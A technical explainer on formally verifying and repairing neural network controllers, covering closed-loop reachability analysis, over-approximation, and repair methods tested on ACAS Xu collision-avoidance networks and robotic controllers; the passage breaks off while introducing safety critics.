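# Repairing and retraining neural network controllers with formal verification

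## Neural controllers, closed-loop verification and the repair problem

A neural network controller is a neural network that chooses the actions of a vehicle or other machine. At regular intervals, often many times a second, it receives measurements of the system's state, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, and outputs an action, such as an acceleration. Engineers usually train the network to collect more reward in simulated runs (reinforcement learning) or to imitate an existing controller. Either way, the controller can perform well on average but fail in states that were rare in training. Formal verification addresses this problem by using a computer to prove mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers.

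Trained controllers often fail this check. One response is repair, which means changing the existing controller until it passes while keeping it close to the original.

### The feedback loop and its specification

A controller (or policy) is a function π that maps the state of a system to an action. Write x(t) for the state at control step t, and f for the dynamics, the function that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Together they form a closed loop:

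x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Each action changes the state, and the new state is the controller's next input. The physical system moves continuously, so in most models the controller holds each action constant until its next update.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) records a yearly friendly competition between closed-loop verification tools. Its adaptive cruise control benchmark is a typical small case. A network with five layers of 20 neurons each receives five numbers, including the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed. It outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 s.

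A specification is the formal statement of what must hold. For safety, it consists of a start set (the states in which a run may begin), an unsafe set (the states that no run may enter) and a horizon (how long the requirement applies). In the cruise control benchmark, both cars start at 30 to 32 m/s, with positions and speeds anywhere in a given range, and the car ahead suddenly slows. For the next 5 s, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 s, a total of about 52 m at 30 m/s. A reach-avoid specification adds a goal set that the system must reach in time. More complicated requirements can be written in temporal logics, which extend ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One of these, signal temporal logic, also assigns each run a number, its robustness, that measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula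 (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Some repair methods use that number as a training signal.

We can also verify the network without the loop, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call step-wise verification in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the network must never rank "forward" above both "left" and "right" for any sensor reading within a noise bound. The check doesn't use a model of the robot's motion. Step-wise tools are more mature than closed-loop ones, and all but one of the formal methods in the survey's table are step-wise. But a policy that passes at every step can still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors compound and each action affects later states.

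### Pushing a set of states forward

Simulation tests one start state at a time, and a start set contains infinitely many. A closed-loop verifier works on the whole set at once. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) defines the reachable sets recursively. R(0) is the start set, and R(t+1) contains every state f(x, π(x)) for x in R(t), where π is the controller and f is the system dynamics. If no R(t) up to the horizon intersects the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the horizon. A reach-avoid specification also requires the last set to lie inside the goal set. If every set so far is safe and R(t+1) lies inside R(t), the system is safe for all time, because every later state also stays inside R(t).

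Computing these sets exactly is infeasible in general. Even for a single network with ReLU units, neurons that output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, checking an input-output condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. In a closed loop, the safety question can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that this is the case for physical systems with non-linear dynamics, whatever the controller. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) derives undecidability from the feedback itself. A feedforward network has no memory, but in a loop the state of the physical system serves as memory, so the combination can simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal abstract computer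 whose behaviour no algorithm can predict in general.

Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and usually other states too. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set.

The drawback is looseness, which can build up quickly. For example, if the state is a single number with dynamics x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the controller outputs u = −x/2, the true reachable set from the start set [−1, 1] halves at every step. A verifier that bounds state and action separately places the state in [−1, 1] and the action in [−0.5, 0.5], so their sum lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. The next step gives [−2.25, 2.25], and after ten steps the interval is roughly [−58, 58], while the true one is about [−0.001, 0.001]. If the unsafe set began at x = 2, verification would fail at the second step, even though the system never leaves its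 start set.

The error comes from pairing the state 1 with the action +0.5, although the controller outputs −0.5 there. Everett and colleagues avoid this by bounding the network's output above and below with linear functions of the state. They carry these functions through the dynamics, which preserves the cancellation between state and action. This would give the exact answer in the one-number example, but the bounds are still somewhat loose for a real network.

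Slack also accumulates from one step to the next. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes concrete from symbolic reachability. Concrete reachability computes new plain bounds at every step and discards how the state's coordinates depend on each other and on earlier states. Symbolic reachability expresses the bounds at each step in terms of the start state, which preserves those dependencies and gives tighter sets. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also warns that repeated one-step analysis can become too coarse, and describes analysing k steps jointly as the alternative, which requires solving a larger optimisation problem each time.

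The other remedy is to cut the start set into pieces and verify each one. Everett and colleagues combined this with a type of optimisation that takes less computation, and got bounds ten times tighter than those of the previous best method in half the computing time. The number of pieces grows fast for larger systems. In the 2026 competition, the tool CROWN-Reach split the start set of a quadrotor with twelve state variables into 1,024 boxes and took nearly an hour to verify them. The networks in that competition had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

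### What a pass proves and what a failure leaves open

A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdict is always correct for the model under analysis. Boetius, Leue and Sutter call a method complete if it is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists (*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, 2023). Some tools for single networks are both sound and complete. For closed loops, the undecidability results rule out a tool that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every system. Practical tools remain sound and return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose.

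Verification proves that a model of the closed loop meets its specification, and small differences between models can change the result. One benchmark in the 2026 competition requires a network to bring a pendulum's angle into a given range within half a second and hold it there for another half second. Three tools verified the controller assuming that it updates its action every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and the same controller fails under that assumption because a run from a corner of the start set misses the range. Both results can be right, since they concern different closed loops.

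Many verification algorithms also assume exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. For this reason, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) had to rewrite the competition rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when run in one fixed software environment. Close to the boundary, the outcome can still depend on the order in which a program does its calculations, so an algorithm's theoretical soundness does not settle these cases.

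When verification fails, the reported counterexample may be real or spurious, and the competition results contain clear examples of both. In the airplane benchmark, the counterexample is real. When started at the highest value of every coordinate in the start set, the simulated airplane leaves its permitted range within seven control periods. Because an ordinary simulation is not a proof, JuliaReach encloses that run in a rigorously computed set. In the double pendulum benchmark, the failure was spurious. CORA's bounds were too loose to determine whether one of the two controllers was safe, but CROWN-Reach proved that controller safe after splitting the start set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach did so with 72.

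Often nobody knows which case applies. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) describes a controller trained to steer a simulated car past two obstacles. The controller never failed in 1,000 simulated runs, yet reachability analysis reported a possible violation after three steps. Sampling may have missed rare unsafe states, or those states may exist only in the over-approximation. This matters for repair because a spurious counterexample can be removed either by making the verifier more precise, which leaves the controller unchanged, or by changing the controller, which may make it perform worse just to obtain a proof.

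### Repair as an optimisation problem

Boetius and colleagues give repair a precise form for a network on its own. Let θ stand for the network's weights, X for the set of inputs that the specification covers, and s for a function that is zero or positive exactly when an output is acceptable. The repair problem is then:

minimise J(θ), subject to s(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

The performance measure J can be the original training loss or the distance between the new and old weights. Since X contains infinitely many inputs, the problem has infinitely many constraints. Checking whether a candidate θ satisfies them all is the verification problem again, so a repair method that gives a guarantee has to include a proof.

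For a closed loop, Kresse and colleagues ask for a controller that a reachability analysis certifies as safe and that retains as much of the old behaviour as possible. With π₀ for the old controller, π′ for the new one and d for a measure of how far they differ, this amounts to:

minimise d(π′, π₀), subject to: the over-approximated reachable set of π′ misses the unsafe set

The constraint now refers to the computed reachable set, so it excludes some safe controllers that the verifier cannot certify. It also no longer splits into one condition per input, because if a repair changes the action in one state, the system visits different states afterwards, and the verifier has to recompute the reachable set from that point on.

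The choice of d matters because a small change to the weights can shift the network's output everywhere, including in states where it was fine. Changing the actions in a few regions leaves the output elsewhere as it was, even if the changes in those regions are large. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) requires the repaired controller to succeed from every start state where the old one did. Whatever the measure, finding the minimum usually takes too much computation. Kresse and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest repair to a strategy is NP-complete even in finite games, which have no continuous dynamics. Their own method accepts the best solution found within a time limit.

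Repair corrects the existing controller itself, so the repaired controller needs no monitor. Shielding leaves the controller unchanged and uses a monitor to override dangerous actions while the system runs. Training a new controller from scratch discards the old one, along with any testing and tuning it has accumulated, and can introduce failures that the old one did not have.

### Why the faulty action comes before the violation

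Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 20 m/s. The car ahead holds its speed, and full braking by the following car reduces the closing speed by 5 m/s every second. The closing speed reaches zero after 4 s, during which the gap shrinks by v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. To avoid contact, the following car must start full braking while the gap is more than 40 m.

At a gap of 30 m, a specification that forbids only contact still holds. But even full braking from here leads to a collision after 2 s, at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and any weaker braking leads to an earlier one. The state therefore belongs to the losing set, the set of states from which no sequence of available actions avoids an eventual violation. For this car, the losing set contains every state whose gap is at most v²/10 metres, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This limit is 10 m at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s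 and 90 m at 30 m/s.

Suppose a faulty controller updates its action every 0.1 s and never brakes. The violation appears when the gap reaches zero. The car passed the 40 m mark 2 s earlier, so the last action that could have prevented the collision lies about 20 control steps before the step at which the verifier reports it. A repair method that looks back only one step would replace the action taken 2 m from contact with full braking. This would meet the one-step constraint, because a gap of 2.5 cm would remain after that step, but the car would still be closing at 19.5 m/s and would collide during the next step.

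Closed-loop repair differs from correcting a single output because the action that needs to change may come before the violation. For a network on its own, the counterexample is an input for which the output must change. In a closed loop, the counterexample shows where the violation occurs, and the repair method must still work out how far back a different action would have prevented it. The method must then check that the new action does not cause another violation later.

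Knowing the losing set removes most of the difficulty, because it is then enough to forbid every action that could lead into the set at the next step. A formula gives this set for the braking car, but most systems have no such formula. Kresse and colleagues note that computing the set exactly can be intractable, and is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Methods therefore search backwards from the failure over several steps, or use a substitute such as a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states.

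### Routes to a verified controller

Many repair methods retrain the network on the counterexamples found and verify it again, in a loop. Others edit the weights under explicit constraints, or attach patches that act only in chosen regions of the state space. Training can also use the verifier's own bounds, so that the network becomes easier to prove safe as it learns, and a safety certificate can be trained alongside the controller. Some researchers replace the network with a decision tree distilled from it, because the tree's threshold tests are simpler to analyse. Every result should be judged on whether the controller still does its job and whether a tool can still verify it. Safety figures mean little without the return, the total reward collected in a run, because a car that brakes permanently never hits the one ahead but also never reaches its destination. Whether a tool can verify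 the result depends on the controller as much as on the tool. On a navigation task in the 2026 competition, CORA took 412 s to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 s to verify one of the same size whose training had used whole sets of states. JuliaReach could verify only the second network.

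## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: correcting single decisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of advisories takes up a lot of memory, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

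Researchers check these networks against ten rules. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe one of them in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*. It applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In that situation, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest score, which marks the worst advice.

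Each rule specifies a box of inputs and the outputs forbidden for them, and doesn't include a model of how the aircraft move. Checking a rule is therefore step-wise verification, and a repair method doesn't have to search for an earlier faulty action. But a network that obeys all ten rules could still guide two aircraft into a collision over several turns.

### Retraining on the exact unsafe regions

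Of the 45 networks, 35 break at least one rule. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) repaired all 35 by alternating exact verification with retraining.

Verification starts with the box of inputs that a rule covers and passes it through the network one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input is positive across the whole set, the set passes through unchanged. If it is negative throughout, the neuron's coordinate becomes zero. If it takes both signs, the method cuts the set in two where the neuron's input is zero and continues with each part. On each final piece, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so the outputs form a convex polytope (a shape with flat sides). The method intersects each polytope with the forbidden set and traces the overlap back to the inputs that produced it, which gives every input that breaks the rule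 and no spurious counterexamples.

The number of pieces can double at every neuron, so n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. In an earlier version of the work, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) used over-approximation to discard safe pieces early, which made the analysis five times faster and halved its memory use.

The next step turns the unsafe regions into a training signal. For each corner y of each unsafe output polytope, the method finds the nearest safe output ŷ. The loss is the sum of the distances over all corners:

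L(θ) = Σ ‖y(θ) − ŷ‖

Suppose "clear of conflict" wrongly has the highest score, 5, and the next highest score is 4. In the nearest safe output, both scores are 4.5 and the other three are unchanged. The method aims slightly beyond that point. Gradient descent then reduces the loss for 200 passes, and the method computes the unsafe regions again. It stops when none are left or after 100 rounds, so it isn't guaranteed to succeed. When it does succeed, the last round of verification proves that no unsafe regions remain.

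A second version adds a loss term that penalizes deviation from the original network's output. The original training data are not public, so Yang and colleagues sampled 10,000 inputs for training and 5,000 for testing, and labelled them with the original network's output. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the network before repair. They compared both versions with ART, a retraining method that uses over-approximated output sets.

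| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with tighter bounds | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Exact regions, distance loss only | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Exact regions, with a loss for departing from old answers | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

A mean accuracy of 99.83% means eight or nine changed answers out of 5,000. The last row slightly overstates performance because it takes the best of six training settings for each network, whereas the distance loss alone used one setting throughout and needed no training data. The test inputs were drawn uniformly from the whole input space, so the figures don't measure how often the advice changes in real aircraft encounters.

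Looser bounds can also damage behaviour that was already correct. One network broke rule 2 but obeyed rules 3 and 4. Exact repair left its outputs under rules 3 and 4 almost unchanged, while ART changed the whole set of outputs.

The exact method is slow when a rule covers a large input box. For 33 of the networks, it took 65.5 s on average, compared with 89.2 s for ART with tighter bounds. The rules for the other two networks cover much larger boxes, and the exact method took about two hours to repair one and about one hour to repair the other. ART with tighter bounds took about 90 s for each.

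The second benchmark is a simulated rocket that must land on a moving barge. Its controller receives nine numbers and sets the main engine's power, the engine's angle and the side thrusters. One rule applies when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and is not rotating back. The controller must then turn the engine or fire the side thrusters in the direction that stops the rocket from tilting further.

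Here Yang and colleagues replaced the distance loss with reinforcement learning. They started a simulated landing from each corner of the unsafe input regions and gave every unsafe action the lowest reward in the controller's earlier experience. They repaired three controllers five times each, and all 15 repairs passed verification after two to six rounds, which took 5 to 44 minutes. Average reward over 1,000 test landings rose in 11 repairs and fell in four, with changes from +8.8% to −16.5%. One controller gained 8.5% in one repair and lost 16.5% in another, so it is worth running the repair several times and keeping the best result. The proof covers only the two rules about single actions, so whether the rocket lands safely still has to be tested in simulation.

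### Small weight changes and their side effects

Instead of retraining, we can treat the weight change as an unknown and solve for it. Suppose the last hidden layer of a network outputs the features (1, 2) for some input, and the output neuron has weights (1, 1). The output is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, but a rule demands at most 2. If the weights change by (a, b), the new output is 3 + a + 2b, so the rule requires:

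a + 2b ≤ −1

Many changes satisfy this, and which one is smallest depends on how we measure size. The smallest change in the Euclidean norm, √(a² + b²), is (−0.2, −0.4), which gives the weights (0.8, 0.6). The smallest change in the sum of absolute values, |a| + |b|, is (0, −0.5), which gives (1, 0.5). Both bring the output to exactly 2.

The two edits differ on other inputs. For an input with features (2, 0), the original output of 2 is correct. The first edit lowers it to 1.6, while the second leaves it unchanged. For features (0, 2), the original output is also 2, but the first edit lowers it to 1.2 and the second lowers it to 1. So neither measure ensures that correct outputs on other inputs stay the same.

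The example is easy because the edited weights are in the last layer. If we edit an earlier layer, the result passes through more ReLU neurons, and the output is no longer a linear function of the change. If we edit several layers at once, the unknowns also multiply each other. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, therefore change only one layer at a time. For a given faulty input, the outputs of the preceding layers stay fixed, so the weight changes are the only unknowns. The method builds a new network that takes these changes as inputs and computes what the edited network would output for the faulty input. An existing verifier can then determine whether any change of at most a given size corrects the output. A binary search over that size finds the smallest change, up to a small tolerance.

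This corrects a list of inputs, but a rule covers infinitely many. The remedy is to verify the edited network, add any new faulty inputs to the list and solve again. If the process ends, the edit satisfies the whole rule and is the smallest for that layer, because any edit that satisfies the rule must also correct the inputs on the list. However, each faulty input adds another copy of the network to the verifier's problem, and solving time can grow exponentially with the problem's size. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, later extended the approach to changes in several layers.

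Complexity theory also gives a reason to expect repair to be difficult. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet a specification. The new weights must work for every input, so the problem combines a search over weights with a check over inputs. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP. The paper conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class. If so, repair would be harder than verification under standard assumptions, because finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete.

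Minimal edits can have severe side effects. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, tested networks edited with Goldberger and colleagues' method. The original network recognised handwritten digits with 96.8% accuracy. Its developers had also trained it to give fixed answers to certain images so that they could recognise copies of it, and the edits had to change those answers. Accuracy fell to 87.5% after one correction, 57.1% after five and 6.7% after 25, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. The test used images rather than aircraft encounters, but editing weights can do the same damage in any network.

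### Repair by linear programming

Changing a weight in an early layer changes both the numbers passed to later layers and which neurons switch on for which inputs. The second effect makes the output bend abruptly as the weight varies. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy stays unchanged and determines which neurons are on. The repair changes only the weights of the second copy, which calculates the output using the first copy's on-off settings.

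With the settings fixed, the output depends linearly on the weights of any single layer in the second copy. If N(x) is the original output, Δ the change to that layer and J(x) the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's weights, the new output is:

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

This formula is exact here for a change of any size, whereas in an ordinary network it is only an approximation for small changes. Each requirement on the output therefore becomes a linear inequality in Δ, as in the two-weight example. Finding the smallest Δ, measured by the sum of absolute values or by the largest single change, is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. The method either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that meets the requirements or proves that none exists.

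The same construction handles infinitely many inputs. Since the first copy doesn't change, the boundaries between the network's linear pieces stay where they were, and a linear function keeps a whole polytope within convex limits if it keeps the corners within them. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, a network outputs −x for x between 0 and 1, and −1 for x between 1 and 2. The output must be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The method needs to check only x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where the outputs are −0.5, −1 and −1. Reducing a single weight from 1 to 0.8 changes them to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, so the whole interval meets the requirement.

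Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an ACAS Xu network that breaks rule 8 on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input box. They were limited to two dimensions because the available algorithm for finding all the linear pieces could handle no more on networks of this size. Rule 8 permits either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express "either … or", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the faulty network already scored higher. The method could repair only the last layer, and it proved that no change to any other single layer would work.

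The repair took 21.2 s and corrected every point on the ten slices. Of 5,466 other inputs that had broken the rule, 5,176 (94.69%) now obeyed it, and none of 5,466 previously correct inputs became wrong. Fine-tuning, meaning further gradient descent on sampled faulty inputs, corrected slightly more of the other faulty inputs (about 96%) but made 650 correct ones wrong. It had still not fixed all its own training points when the experimenters stopped it after 78 minutes. The network repaired by linear programming also breaks rule 8, on the remaining 290 inputs. Its guarantee holds only on the slices, which have zero volume in a five-dimensional box.

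The two copies double the number of parameters, and a verifier must be able to handle their unusual structure. The repaired network's output can also jump, because a neuron in the edited copy may have a nonzero value at the point where it switches on. In an ordinary network, a ReLU neuron outputs zero at that point, so the output changes without a jump. Jumps matter little for a choice among five advisories, but a controller that sets a continuous action could change its command abruptly.

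### Patches for chosen regions

A repair can also keep the old weights and act only where the network is wrong. Dong and colleagues divide a rule's input box into smaller boxes and make a corrected version of the network for each box that fails verification. Each corrected version holds the outputs of a few neurons at constant values, chosen using a counterexample. At run time, a gate checks which box the input falls in and selects the matching version.

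The method succeeded in 98.46% of the ACAS Xu repairs and took 6.5 minutes on average. Across all the networks tested, including image classifiers, the repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.51% of inputs. Verification proves that each repaired network is safe on its own box, but nothing limits how much the network's behaviour changes inside that box.

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, works with the network's own linear pieces and does limit the change. For each faulty piece A it adds two components. The first is a correction p(x), a linear function plus a constant, which a linear program chooses so that the corrected output obeys the rule everywhere in A and the largest correction is as small as possible. The second is a small support network g(x), which equals 1 inside A and falls to 0 just outside it. With σ for the ReLU function and K for an upper limit on the size of p, the patch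 is:

h(x) = σ(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − σ(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

Inside A, where g is 1, the terms with K cancel and the patch h equals p(x). Where g is 0, both ReLU terms are zero because p never exceeds K, so the patch has no effect. The repaired network, which is the old one plus h, is still an ordinary continuous ReLU network.

Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and must output a number between 0 and 2. On its one faulty piece, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Subtracting a third of the output would reduce the range on this piece from 0–3 to 0–2. The largest correction would be 1, at the corner, and no repair could have a smaller maximum because the output there must fall from 3 to at most 2.

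The patch has to fade out at the edge of the piece, and a parameter γ sets how fast. In this example, the correction lowers the output at the edge point (0.5, 1) from 1.5 to 1. With γ = 10, the patch vanishes by x₁ = 0.45, where the output is 1.45. The output changes by 0.45 over a distance of 0.05, a slope of 9, whereas no slope in the original network exceeds 3. A steep slope is harmless when the network only ranks advisories, but it could be a problem in a closed loop such as a cruise controller, where nearby states would get quite different accelerations.

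Fu and Li prove that REASSURE corrects every faulty piece on its list, always finds a patch and runs in polynomial time. For a large enough γ, it leaves pieces that don't touch a patched one exactly as they were, and neighbouring pieces that satisfied the rule still satisfy it. Fu and Li leave the question of how large γ must be to future work. The list must also be complete for the whole rule to hold, since an unlisted faulty piece gets no patch.

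The experiment compared REASSURE with a linear-programming method on HCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons, because the linear-programming method could not handle ACAS Xu's five inputs. The network must advise "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, but it broke this rule on 87 linear pieces. Both methods corrected all of them. REASSURE took 2.5 s and changed the accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. Linear programming on the first hidden layer took 26 s and lowered the accuracy to 85.6%, while on the last layer it lowered the accuracy to 70.5%.

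Unlike Fu and Li, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that no correct input became wrong, but the two experiments used different networks and measured side effects differently. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested inputs sampled in a similar way to their counterexamples, while Fu and Li tested the network's whole training set. An edit can preserve correct behaviour near the repaired region and still change the advice elsewhere, so testing the whole training set better shows whether the network still works as intended.

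REASSURE's disadvantage is that every patch enlarges the network. Each patch in this test added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches added about 5,700 to a network that began with about 3,000. The two-copy network adds only 3,000, however many pieces need correction. Patching adds fewer parameters when only a handful of pieces are faulty, but when many are, it adds more parameters and also gives a verifier many more ReLU neurons to analyse.

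### Repairs that keep the network's architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this growth by changing only the values of existing parameters. Its tool, APRNN, takes a polytope defined by its corners and guarantees that the repaired network meets the specification at every point inside it. On image classifiers and ACAS Xu networks, APRNN was more efficient than both REASSURE and Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, scaled better, and corrected more of the similar errors outside the repaired set.

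The tool lists every corner of an input set, so in practice it can only handle sets with few enough corners to list. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. That is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but a box around a 784-pixel image has far too many to list. Repairs on images therefore have to use sets with fewer corners, such as the line between two pictures.

Keeping the architecture also helps with verification, because the repaired network works with the same tools as the old one and has no extra neurons. Those tools have become much faster on these networks. The first checks of the ACAS Xu rules took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* allowed 116 s for each of 186 combinations of network and rule.

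More recent work replaces exact linear pieces with bounds. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repair classifiers that give different answers to people who differ only in attributes such as gender or age. Their method, ProF, first retrains the early layers so that similar people produce similar features. It then bounds those features over each set of similar people and looks for a change to the last layer that gives everyone in the set the same answer. It finds this change by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

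Looser bounds require larger edits. In a small example from Ma and colleagues, the output should never be negative. Its true minimum is −0.6, but simple interval bounds put it at −1.8 because they ignore how two neurons depend on the same inputs. Using those bounds, a repair that raised the output by a constant would have to add 1.8, three times the necessary amount. ProF therefore uses symbolic bounds. On average, it removed about 93% of the unfairness across the full input space, although the proof covers only the sets chosen for repair. The approach isn't specific to fairness, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it on controllers.

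Other researchers have given up the guarantee in order to repair larger networks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, argue that methods based on constraint solving often struggle with large, complex networks. Their method estimates which neurons contribute most to an error and searches for better weights for those neurons alone. It reduces the error rate, typically lowering accuracy by less than 2%, but does not prove that any error is gone. There is little reason to give up the guarantee for networks with 300 neurons, since exact repair took about a minute for most of the ACAS Xu networks and two hours for the hardest.

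## Retraining on counterexamples, and whether the loop ends

Yang and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu networks by alternating verification with retraining. Their method computes every unsafe region exactly, but the same pattern works with any tool that can return a single violating input. This counterexample-guided loop has four steps:

1. Start with the trained network and an empty list.
2. Search for an input that violates the specification. If a verifier proves that there is none, stop.
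3. Add the violating input to the list.
4. Retrain the network to meet the specification on every listed input while performing as well as possible, then return to step 2.

The list keeps old counterexamples because retraining on the newest one alone could bring back an earlier fault. For step 4, Boetius and colleagues mostly used the retraining procedure of a tool called SpecRepair, which adds a penalty to the performance measure J:

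J(θ) + w · Σ max(0, −s(net_θ(xᵢ)))

The xᵢ are the listed inputs, s is negative for an unacceptable output, and w is the penalty weight. Each input that violates the specification adds the size of its violation to the sum, and the others add nothing.

Boetius and colleagues treat repair as robust optimisation, meaning optimisation under constraints that must hold for every value of an uncertain quantity, in this case the input. A network meets its specification exactly when its worst violation is not positive, so the infinitely many constraints reduce to one that contains a maximum:

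minimise J(θ) over θ, subject to: max over x in X of −s(net_θ(x)) ≤ 0

The verifier solves the inner problem of maximizing over inputs, and retraining solves the outer problem using only the constraints from counterexamples collected so far. Whenever the loop ends, it returns an optimal repair, because every repair that meets the full specification also corrects those counterexamples. Goldberger and colleagues' edits are minimal for the same reason. In practice, however, retraining by gradient descent usually finds only a local optimum.

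### Learning from a planner

In a closed loop, a counterexample is a whole run, and step 4 requires knowing which of its actions to change. In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019) use a model predictive controller (MPC) to find these. An MPC plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first action and then plans again. This takes a lot of computation, so they use it only as a teacher for small networks that steer a simulated car or quadrotor along a path. The vehicle must stay within a fixed distance of the path until it reaches the target.

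After a failed run, the method computes the MPC's action at the states along that run. It adds a state to the training data if the MPC's action differs enough from the network's. The new data can therefore include states from long before the violation, when a different action could still have prevented it.

The method finds failed runs with a falsifier, a search that can discover violations but can't prove that none exist. The falsifier simulates a run and finds the moment when the vehicle comes closest to leaving the permitted region. It then differentiates through the dynamics and the network to find a change in the start state that would bring the vehicle closer to the edge. Random restarts keep the search from getting stuck.

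Clavière and colleagues compared this search with random sampling on controllers taken from the middle of training. For each of ten quadrotor controllers, the gradient search found between 7 and 47 counterexamples, while 250 random runs found none. For the car, the gradient search found counterexamples in 12 of 13 controllers, and random sampling found them in five. On the remaining car controller, random sampling found two counterexamples and the gradient search found none, so a loop relying only on the gradient search could have accepted a faulty controller.

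The full loop stopped on 44 of 50 tasks, 24 of 25 for the quadrotor and 20 of 25 for the car. Forty of these took at most five rounds, and the other four took between 7 and 21. The other six tasks were unfinished after 25 rounds. Clavière and colleagues chose the network sizes at random, and all five unfinished car networks had only three or four neurons in their first layer. The unfinished quadrotor task had by far the most sharply curved path. Some of these networks may have been too small for the task, in which case more rounds would not have helped.

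When this loop stops, the falsifier has found no violation within its budget, but this does not prove that the controller is safe. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) also trains a tracking controller on counterexamples, but finds them with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula has a solution.

### A learned critic in place of a rule for single actions

Without a teacher, the retraining loop needs another way to judge actions. A rule for a single network gives s(net(x)) directly, along with a gradient for retraining. In a closed loop, however, an action's safety depends on the rest of the run. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, point out that every check then requires a simulation, and that gradients can become extremely large when they pass through the same controller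 many times.

They propose training a safety critic, a model that predicts how safe the rest of a run will be. Let c(x) be a number that is zero or positive exactly when state x is safe. The critic learns to approximate the lowest value of c along the run that the current controller produces from x(0):

V(x(0)) = min over t of c(x(t))

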